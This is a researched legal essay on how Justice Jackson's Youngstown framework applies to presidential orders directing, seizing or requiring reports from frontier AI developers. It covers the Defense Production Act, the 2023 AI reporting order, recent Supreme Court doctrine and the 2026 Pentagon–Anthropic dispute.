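# Justice Jackson's Youngstown Test and Presidential Power over Frontier AI

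## What did the Steel Seizure case decide, and how does Jackson's test work?

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Steel Seizure case of 1952, the US Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from taking over most of the country's steel mills. Judges still use Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion to decide what a President may do without Congress. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three groups: those Congress has authorised, those on which it has been silent, and those it opposes.

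The test now matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A President may want to direct or seize those companies, make them report on their models, keep foreigners from using their products, or displace state AI laws. Each of these actions requires legal authority, and most of the available statutes are older than the technology.

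### The seizure and the vote

In late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers failed to agree on a new contract. President Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them. The union accepted the Board's terms, the companies refused them, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. The company presidents stayed on as managers for the United States. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and wrote again on 21 April to say that Congress could reject his decision, but Congress took no action.

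The companies sued. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge told the trial court that the seizure rested on the President's inherent powers, not on any statute. The trial judge ruled against the government, and the justices took up the case within days. On 2 June, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the companies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

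Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. Truman had given reasons for a policy, proclaimed it and empowered an official to write further rules under it. Black considered this lawmaking, which belongs to Congress, even if earlier Presidents might have seized businesses in the same way. On this view, a President who acts without authority from a statute or the Constitution loses, whether Congress opposed the act or never considered it.

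Most of Black's colleagues would not go so far. All five justices who voted with him also wrote separately, and an encyclopedia entry, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, counts only Black and William O. Douglas as insisting on specific authority for a seizure. Justice Tom Clark thought that a President could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure for it. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, argued that Truman was carrying out the laws, because Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defence and military aid since the outbreak of the Korean War and those programmes needed steel. Black wrote the opinion of the Court, but later courts have used Jackson's because it describes what happens when Congress has not spoken clearly.

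### The three categories

Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, and he opened by admitting that this experience shaped his views more than the case law did. He wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" with what Congress has done. He sorted situations into three groups, which he acknowledged were somewhat over-simplified.

1. **Category one.** The President acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation, and "his authority is at its maximum". He has his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate. A challenger carries a heavy burden, and if the act is still unconstitutional, that usually means that no part of the federal government could have done it.
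2. **Category two.** Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President has only his own powers, but there is "a zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, or in which nobody is sure who holds it. Congressional inertia may in practice invite him to act. Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than legal theory.
3. **Category three.** The President goes against Congress's expressed or implied will, and "his power is at its lowest ebb". He has his own powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold him only by holding that Congress may not legislate on the matter at all.

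In category three, the outcome depends mostly on subtracting Congress's powers from the President's. Congress can plainly authorise the taking of private property, so the subtraction leaves the President very little authority to seize a steel mill.

Jackson then applied the test to Truman's order. It fell outside category one because the government conceded that Congress had not authorised the seizure, and outside category two because Congress "has not left seizure of private property an open field". In his footnotes, Jackson cited three laws under which Congress had already chosen its methods.

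The Selective Service Act of 1948 came closest to what Truman wanted. Under section 18, the President could order goods that the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission needed, and could take immediate possession of the plant if the producer refused or failed to fill the order in time. Truman had placed no such orders. Section 201 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute for steering private industry toward national defence, let the government acquire property by condemnation, the ordinary legal process for taking property and paying for it. Congress has since let that part of the Act lapse. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 covered strikes that threatened the whole economy. It provided for a board of inquiry, then a court injunction that could hold off a strike for 80 days, then a report to Congress. Bailey's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* points out that Truman disliked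 this law, which Congress had passed over his veto. Truman's lawyers argued that the Wage Stabilization Board had already delayed the strike by 99 days, longer than Taft-Hartley could have. Clark replied that neither procedure ended in a power to seize.

The government did not rest the seizure in *Youngstown* on the DPA, though some later accounts wrongly describe the case as one about a President who stretched the Act. The government's lawyers called the seizure provisions of section 201 "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The confusion may come from Justice Felix Frankfurter's concurrence, in which he considered and rejected a claim that the DPA's chapter on labour disputes had implicitly restored the power to seize.

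Truman's seizure fell into category three, so Jackson considered whether any presidential power could still support it. In his view, the clause vesting "the executive Power" did not grant every conceivable executive power, and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed reaches only as far as there is law. He would give a President the widest latitude to use the armed forces against the outside world, but the title did not make him "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". The framers had known about emergencies but made almost no provision for them, and Jackson suspected this was because they knew that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Congress could always lend the President such powers by statute, and in 1939 the Attorney General had counted ninety-nine such grants.

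The government's best precedent was Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant in California, when Jackson was Attorney General. Jackson answered that the company had been under contract to supply the government, that its owners had nearly consented, and that a 1940 act of Congress allowed the seizure of plants that refused government orders.

### Reading the silence of Congress

Congress rarely forbids something explicitly, so much depends on how a court interprets its silence. The leading case is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Carter had agreed to end lawsuits by Americans against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Reagan carried out the agreement. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for studies at the site of a planned nuclear plant, and it challenged both steps the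 Presidents had taken against such claims.

The U.S. Supreme Court treated the steps separately. It placed cancelling the firm's hold on frozen Iranian assets and moving those assets abroad in category one, because both were authorised by the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on dealings with foreign countries and their property in a declared emergency. No statute authorised suspending the lawsuits, but the Court upheld that step too because it inferred that Congress had consented. Presidents had long settled such claims by agreement with foreign governments, at least ten times since 1952. Congress knew of the practice and had set up a commission in 1949 to distribute the proceeds. After the Iran deal, it held hearings but passed nothing against it. The Court also loosened Jackson's scheme, holding that an executive act falls "at some point along a spectrum"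 from explicit authorisation to explicit prohibition rather than into one of three categories.

The inference has limits. In 1981 the Court relied on a long practice together with statutes built around it, and it stressed how narrow its decision was. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it refused to extend the claims-settlement practice to cover a presidential order to state courts. Congress's silence after a single bold act is much weaker evidence of approval. Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress twice and heard nothing, but he still lost in court.

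Three situations need keeping apart here, because in all of them one can say that Congress "has not acted".

While writing the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, Congress considered letting the President seize plants to stop strikes, and the House rejected one such amendment by more than three to one. Frankfurter thought this was as good as a prohibition, because Congress had made its will known "as though it had said so in so many words". The vote was strong evidence because Congress enacted a different remedy for the same problem at the same time. Bills fail for many reasons, so a failed bill is weaker evidence when Congress enacts no alternative. Rejected bills can also help a President. In *Dames & Moore*, the Court noted that the Congress of 1976 had turned down several proposals to limit executive agreements.

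*A bill is still pending.* This does not settle whether the President has the power, because neither chamber has decided anything. The sponsors may believe that the President lacks the power, or may only want to put it on firmer ground. As Frankfurter wrote of the Korean emergency, "The need for new legislation does not enact it." A pending bill also does not take away a power that the President already has.

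If Congress never considered the subject, the act stays in category two. The Court accepted in *Dames & Moore* that Congress cannot foresee everything a President may need to do, and that a failure to delegate does not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security. But because it does not imply approval either, a President who claims acquiescence has to show a practice that Congress knew about and left alone. Frontier AI is only a few years old, so there is little practice to show.

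A President can win even in category three, but very rarely has. In one such case, Congress had directed the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace on the passport of any American born in Jerusalem who requested it. Successive administrations refused because they did not want to take a position on who was sovereign over the city. In 2015 the Court struck the provision down 6–3, holding that the power to recognise foreign states belongs to the President alone, according to SCOTUSblog's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*. In a dissent extracted by the National Constitution Center, Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision "a first" because the Court had never before let a President openly defy a statute on foreign affairs. The majority's reasoning fits Jackson's formula, since Congress had no power over recognition to subtract from the President's. The same reasoning would be hard to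 apply to the regulation of an American industry, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce.

### What counts as authorisation now

A President's lawyers will therefore nearly always claim category one, and the dispute will be over what a statute means. Two recent lines of cases have made such disputes harder for them to win.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a forty-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide the meaning themselves, although they may still conclude that Congress left the agency some discretion within limits. The decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs agencies and not the President personally, but presidential orders to industry usually reach companies through an agency such as the Commerce Department.

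The major questions doctrine goes further by requiring clear authorisation from Congress, rather than just a plausible reading of a statute, when the executive claims power of vast economic or political significance. The Court has used this reasoning against the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and against a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. The doctrine is in tension with Jackson's test, which allowed *implied* authorisation into category one. For the largest claims, implied authorisation is no longer enough, so an order with a plausible but vague statutory basis drops into category two or three.

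Both points arose in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, starting at 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner and reaching 145 per cent on most Chinese goods. On 20 February 2026 the justices held, 6–3, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The six in the majority agreed on the textual reasons. Congress had listed nine things a President may do, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and had not mentioned duties or taxes. The government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. No previous President had used the Act for tariffs in its half-century. The government conceded that Presidents have no tariff power of their own in peacetime, so without IEEPA the tariffs had no legal basis.

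Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was sufficient and did not join that part. The holding binds lower courts, but the part on the doctrine does not because it is a plurality opinion. That part also leaves at least two matters open.

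One is foreign affairs. Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would exempt that field because, he reasoned, Congress means to give Presidents broad discretion there. Roberts rejected the exemption for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, but he left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) finds a further split inside the plurality. Gorsuch would ask whether the President has independent constitutional power over the subject, and would apply the doctrine less strictly if so. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context, not as a special rule. Kavanaugh called Gorsuch's approach "novel and jurisprudentially chaotic". Three justices support an exemption, three rejected it for tariffs and three did not reach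 the point, so it is unclear how the doctrine applies to an order restricting technology exports.

Another question is whether the major questions doctrine applies to the President. Earlier cases mostly concerned agencies, and appeals courts disagreed on whether the doctrine covered presidential orders when President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated. Roberts applied it to the President without exception. Gorsuch wrote that "the President must identify clear statutory authority" for extraordinary delegated power, as quoted in Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law*. The law is moving toward applying the doctrine to presidents, but only three justices have supported that position so far.

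### When an unlawful order is not an unconstitutional one

A President can exceed his authority under a statute without violating the Constitution. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had ignored the procedures in a 1990 statute on military bases. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that claims "simply alleging that the President has exceeded his statutory authority" are not constitutional claims (quoted in Kinkopf 2016). Otherwise, he reasoned, every statutory error would become a constitutional case. He said *Youngstown* was different because Truman's lawyers had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure.

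This gives a President a reason to cite some statute, even one that fits poorly. The dispute is then about the statute's limits, and a court may refuse to review a choice that Congress left to the President's discretion. A challenger also cannot sue the President under the Administrative Procedure Act because, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Dalton*, he is not an "agency". These obstacles do not block every challenge. The steel companies sued Sawyer rather than Truman, and the businesses in the tariff litigation defeated a presidential programme on a purely statutory argument.

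### Four questions for an order about AI

1. **Has Congress authorised this act?** Read the statute that the President cites as a judge would, without deferring to the executive's reading, and check every condition that Congress attached. If the power claimed is vast or new, look for clear words. If the authority is there, the order is in category one, and what remains are the limits on the federal government as a whole, such as the First Amendment.
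2. **If not, has Congress ruled the act out?** Look for a prohibition, for a different procedure that Congress laid down for the same problem, or for a vote rejecting the power. A pending bill does not count. An order against Congress's will is in category three, and an order that meets only silence is in category two.
3. **What power does the Constitution itself give the President here?** In category two a power that he shares with Congress may be enough, and a long practice that Congress knew of and tolerated will help him. In category three he needs a power that Congress cannot touch.
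4. **Who can sue, and on what ground?** Find the official or agency that carries out the order, and separate the complaint that the President exceeded a statute from the complaint that he violated the Constitution. If Congress left the decision to his discretion, a court may never reach the first complaint.

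## Which existing laws reach frontier AI, and did they support the 2023 reporting order?

A President who wants to regulate frontier AI needs a statute to cite. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in July 2024, surveys the candidates. It considers how far existing law would support "AI Oversight", its term for a regime in which the government would track and license the hardware that developers use, track and license the creation of frontier models, and license their release.

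In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI expected a full licensing regime to need substantial new legislation, and thought that the executive should almost never set up a programme of that size without Congress. A President who ordered one under existing law would therefore struggle to reach Jackson's category one, where Congress has authorised the act. That classification is an inference from LawAI's findings, as the paper's main text goes through the statutes one by one and never mentions *Youngstown*.

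LawAI did find statutes that could support parts of such a regime, and ranked them by likely usefulness. The DPA came first, followed by export controls, the emergency-powers statute IEEPA, conditions on federal funding and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). LawAI deliberately included powers that a court might well reject. A programme for controlling dangerous pathogens ranks near the bottom; the health department could in theory stretch it to cover AI models that help people make such pathogens. LawAI estimated how likely the government was to use each power, but not how likely that use was to survive a court challenge.

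Presidents still use several of these laws, often for purposes unrelated to AI. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes recent uses of the DPA, including the Defense Department's purchase of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company.

| Authority | What it could reach | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DPA Title VII, including section 705 | Reports on hardware and model training | President Trump revoked the AI reporting order in January 2025 |
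| DPA Title I | Priority for government orders; distribution of chips and computing power | In force until 11 December 2026 |
| DPA Title III | Subsidies, loans and purchases, with conditions attached | Used for minerals, energy and the $400 million MP Materials deal |
| Export Administration Regulations | Licences to export chips, software and unpublished models | In June 2026 Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models |
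| IEEPA | Dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency, including sales of cloud computing | In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it does not authorise tariffs |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Developers that sell to the government | In July 2025 President Trump set "unbiased AI" conditions for language models that agencies buy |
| FTC Act | Industry studies; unfair or deceptive practices | In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots |

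### What the 2023 order required

Only one of these powers had produced a reporting duty for frontier developers when LawAI wrote. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. In Section 4.2, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

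The companies had to report on three matters "on an ongoing basis":

- their training of such models, and how they protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them;
- how the models performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

Anyone who acquired, developed or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

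Because the definition of a dual-use model was hard to apply, the order set thresholds to use until Commerce could write better ones. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A cluster counted if it sat in one data centre, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

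A developer training a model on 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading training chip at the time, would pass 10^26 operations in roughly 58 days. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but training usually achieves well under that. At an assumed 40 per cent of peak, or 4 × 10^14, the chips together perform 50,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 5 million seconds. Their combined peak is 5 × 10^19 operations a second, only half the threshold for clusters. A company could therefore have to report its model but not its data centre.

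Commerce said it had started requiring reports by 29 January 2024, but it published almost nothing about what it demanded. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a formal rule. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that planned, within the next six months, to start a training run above 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster above the 10^20 line. Those companies would then have had to answer follow-up questions from BIS. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

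### Did section 705 cover the reports?

The order cited the DPA without specifying a provision. Bullock and colleagues identified the provision as section 705 because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" follows that section's wording. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and a 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department. The President may use it for "the enforcement or administration" of the DPA, where the section leaves the judgment of what is necessary to "his discretion", or to study what American industry can do.

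If section 705 covers the reports, the order was in category one and a challenger would have needed a constitutional objection, such as free speech. The dispute was therefore about whether the statute covers them. Twenty states, some libertarian writers and some technology lobbyists questioned the order's legality, and LawAI answered two of their objections in a footnote.

Critics said the DPA is about production and cannot be used to restrict it. LawAI replied that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as injection moulding, and that the Act's stated purpose is the security of the United States. It also had a precedent from 2018, when BIS used section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17 military transport aircraft and included more than ten pages on physical and cyber security spending in its report. More simply, section 4.2 restricted nothing, since a company that filed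 its reports could train and release whatever it liked. The objection would be much stronger against an order that made release depend on the test results.

Section 705 does not require a national emergency, so the critics' objection that AI was not one is their weakest argument. LawAI thought that, at most, the information must be relevant to "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. The definition now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the government had already listed AI among the technologies that matter for national security.

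LawAI itself raised the problem of past practice, but had no such answer to it. Commerce had mostly used section 705 to survey a particular industry at a particular time, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Newsroom America carries a November 2026 announcement of a survey in this older style, in which BIS and the Department of War will question about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence. Requiring companies to report indefinitely, whenever they train a large model, is closer to permanent supervision. Commerce seems to have seen the difficulty. Secretary Gina Raimondo called the programme "a survey", and the proposed rule would have gone into the existing regulations on industrial surveys.

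LawAI was also uneasy about using the power in peacetime. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that peacetime collection of industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. LawAI accepted that his objection isn't legally binding but took it as a sign that the 2023 order was unusually aggressive and raised "potentially troubling issues" of executive overreach. But the objection also supports Biden's reading of the statute, because Bush would have had little reason to complain if section 705 did not allow peacetime collection.

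The fullest case against the order came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) accepted that section 705 was a plausible legal basis for the disclosure rules but argued that the order went beyond the Act's text and history. On her reading, the DPA exists to make sure essential materials are available for national defence. Presidents had used it to expand mining and weapons production, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and obtain ventilators and vaccines during the pandemic. She thought they had already overstepped the Act in some cases, as when Biden invoked it over a shortage of baby formula. She argued that the AI order also overstepped it, because the order addressed dangers that had not yet appeared and social problems with no direct link to defence.

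Her evidence for the social problems is the order's stated concern with discrimination, the labelling of AI-generated content and the displacement of workers. Those passages come from the opening statements of purpose and policy in a very wide-ranging order. The reports under section 4.2 covered training, the security of weights and tests for dangerous capabilities, which are much easier to connect to defence. She also quotes the Act's declared policy, which includes meeting defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". That policy is hard to reconcile with her point about future dangers, because preparing industry in peacetime means dealing with threats that have not arrived.

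Her argument is stronger when she asks what the information was for. Section 705 lets the President collect information from industry only to administer the DPA or study industrial capability. Commerce tried to meet this requirement in its 2024 proposal by explaining that makers of military equipment were building AI models into their products, so the government needed to know how capable and reliable the models were. That would justify periodic reports on what the leading models can do. It would less clearly justify collecting every developer's test results indefinitely, especially if officials meant to use them to supervise safety rather than to plan defence production.

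The order probably belonged in category one, though its open-ended duration was its most vulnerable part. If a court had read section 705 more narrowly, the parts of the order outside that section would have had little legal support. Congress had not forbidden reports on AI, so those parts would most naturally have fallen into category two. A challenger could have argued for category three, because Congress had already specified when and how the government may collect industrial information. In either category, the President would have needed his own constitutional power to make private companies hand over their records, and such a power is difficult to find.

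### Would the newer doctrines change the answer?

*Loper Bright*, which held in 2024 that courts decide what an ambiguous statute means, would have made Commerce's task somewhat harder. A judge would have decided independently what counts as "national defense" or an industry study. The judge would probably have respected the President's discretion under section 705 to decide what information is necessary, but not its use for a purpose outside the Act.

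The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation for claims of vast power, looks like a poor fit. The order only asked a handful of companies for information. The maximum fine for not complying was $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service, which is trivial for a business that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, though the statute also allows up to a year in prison. Section 705 explicitly mentions reports and records, whereas IEEPA does not mention tariffs. A challenger would have stressed that continuous reporting was new and described it as the first step towards regulating an entire industry. That argument would be far stronger against a licence requirement, which section 705 does not mention.

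No court ruled on whether existing law supported the 2023 reporting order. Nobody had sued by July 2024, when LawAI wrote, and the order's revocation six months later left nothing to challenge. A future President also can't claim that Congress approved of this use of the DPA by renewing the act, because no renewal came up while the order was in force.

### Is the DPA still in force?

As of 5 December 2026 the DPA is in force, but most of it will expire on 11 December unless Congress acts. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950. Its authorisation ran out on 30 September 2025, and the powers lapsed until November, when a funding law extended them to 30 January 2026, as Holland & Knight (2025) reported. Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), set the current expiry date. President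 Trump signed the bill in early September, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Congress will probably pass another stopgap funding bill. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that lawmakers were discussing extending government funding into February or March. But funding agencies does not by itself extend the DPA. Because section 2004 sets a calendar date, the next funding bill will need a similar clause to do so.

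The administration is still relying on the Act in the meantime. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October it was directing DPA money to energy projects, including a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In December the Interior Department issued a rule on how it will place priority orders for energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the law has become a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

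A longer renewal is pending. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. As of mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The Congressional Research Service describes several changes that would matter for AI:

- The maximum fine for refusing to supply information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
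- The President could not use the information power to obtain sensitive personal data.
- He could use the power to put government orders first only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.
- A new subcommittee on emerging technology would consider how AI and other fields affect national defence.

None of these changes would expressly require or forbid reports on AI models. While the bill is pending, the President keeps the current authority under section 705.

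Section 705 is among the Defense Production Act (DPA) provisions that expire. Without a renewal, a President who issued a new reporting order on 12 December could not cite section 705, even if the order fitted its wording, and would lose the claim to category one. The order would probably fall into category two, because a missed deadline in a funding dispute is poor evidence that Congress opposes AI reporting. If Congress instead renewed the DPA but deliberately left out section 705, or replaced it with a narrower power, the same order would be much closer to category three.

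The President could also look for another statute, as Bush did when the DPA lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. Mehra notes that Bush reproduced some of the DPA's provisions by executive order. The order cited other laws on military supply, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which Jackson had named in 1952 as an option that Truman ignored. Those laws helped Bush because he wanted industry to fill military orders, but they would be of little use to a President who wanted an AI company's test results.

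## Could a President direct or seize an AI company?

Requiring a company to report on its models is a mild use of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Title I of the Act goes much further by letting a President decide which customers a company must serve first and, on some readings, what it makes. These powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them.

### The powers in Title I

The Defense Production Act's *priorities power* lets the President put a government order ahead of a company's other orders. Under such an order, an AI developer would have to give the government the same model it gives other customers, but sooner. Agencies regularly use this power in defence procurement, including for software and IT services. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls it the Act's workhorse and regards it as well established.

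The President can also make a company accept a government contract if he finds it capable of the work. This is routine for things the company already sells, because the Commerce Department's rules generally require suppliers to take priority orders. Forcing a company to supply something new is largely untested. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, its disaster-relief agency, think the Defense Production Act (DPA) allows it. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, disagrees. He argues that if Congress intended such a power, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce rules partly support him, since a company may refuse an order for an item it does not supply unless Commerce directs otherwise. The nearest precedent for the broad view is a 2020 DPA order under which General Motors made ventilators, but the company had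 already begun that project with a specialist manufacturer.

The *allocations power* has the widest wording. The President may decide how goods, services and facilities are distributed, and may attach whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. Rozenshtein also counts redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic as a use of these broader powers, but Baker found that Presidents had barely used allocations since Korea. He describes the wording as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". But the President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market.

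Courts have said very little about this. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, explains that the government has seldom used the Defense Production Act (DPA) disruptively enough to provoke lawsuits, and that its pandemic uses were mostly voluntary. Ward, a Pentagon official, is one of the writers who mistakenly treat *Youngstown* as a ruling on the DPA.

### The threat to Anthropic

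The AI company Anthropic was a defence supplier in good standing in 2025. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon demanded new terms allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

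On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon partners and other agencies. Or he might use the DPA to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, but he never issued a DPA order.

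The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes for the designation, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for the company. It held that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and denied the company a fair process beforehand. It also held that the designation exceeded section 3252 of Title 10, a law on military purchasing. Anthropic lost only its separation-of-powers claim and some claims against individual agencies. The DPA threat counted against the government, because Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as indispensable a few days before calling it a danger.

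But in the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that Act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk.

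On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government claimed that both procurement laws put its actions in Jackson's category one, but neither court had to decide whether a President could force Anthropic to work for the Pentagon.

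### Five orders to a fictional company

Suppose a President sends five increasingly drastic orders to Tamarack AI, a fictional developer that sells the Pentagon a model under the same two limits as Anthropic's. Rozenshtein does not use Jackson's test, so the categories below are inferences from the statutes, assuming Congress renews Title I.

| Order | Best statutory source | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
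| Serve the government first | Priorities power | One |
| Drop the usage limits | Allocations power | One if a court reads that power broadly, otherwise two |
| Retrain the model | Compelled acceptance of a contract | Two, unless a court rejects Baker's reading |
| Hand over the weights and data centres | Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, or the plant-possession law in Title 10 | Three, unless the order meets one law's conditions |
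| Replace the chief executive | None | Two at best; three if it amounts to a seizure |

The President can point to the plain words of the Act to justify an order that Tamarack serve the government first. Tamarack's best reply is that the Commerce rules let it turn away a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". It could therefore offer the Pentagon first place in the queue and keep both limits. Commerce can override that rule, and the dispute would then be about the limits themselves.

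If the government ordered Tamarack to drop its limits, which is most likely what Hegseth wanted from Anthropic, it would say that it wanted an existing product on new terms. The model would have the same weights and capabilities, and the President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Tamarack would answer that the limits are part of its service and that it sells nobody a version without them, so the government is demanding a new product and Baker's objection applies. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocations power arguably favours the government, though he quotes LawAI's Charlie Bullock as saying that neither argument is "a slam dunk".

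Facts that emerged later in the Anthropic litigation help the government a little. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contracts. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. It had also accepted looser terms for the Pentagon than for commercial customers, which suggests that the terms can be separated from the model. But it had never sold the Pentagon a version without those two limits, which supports the claim that they define the product.

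The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation for claims of vast power, may not apply to such an order. Ward infers from the student-debt case that a programme costing $50 billion might trigger it, though he calls any dollar threshold an oversimplification. A contract like Anthropic's is worth a tiny fraction of that, but political significance also counts, and an order about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would be politically significant. If the President's statutory argument failed, he would probably lose in category two as well. He commands the armed forces that use the model, but Jackson denied that this made him commander of the industries that supply them.

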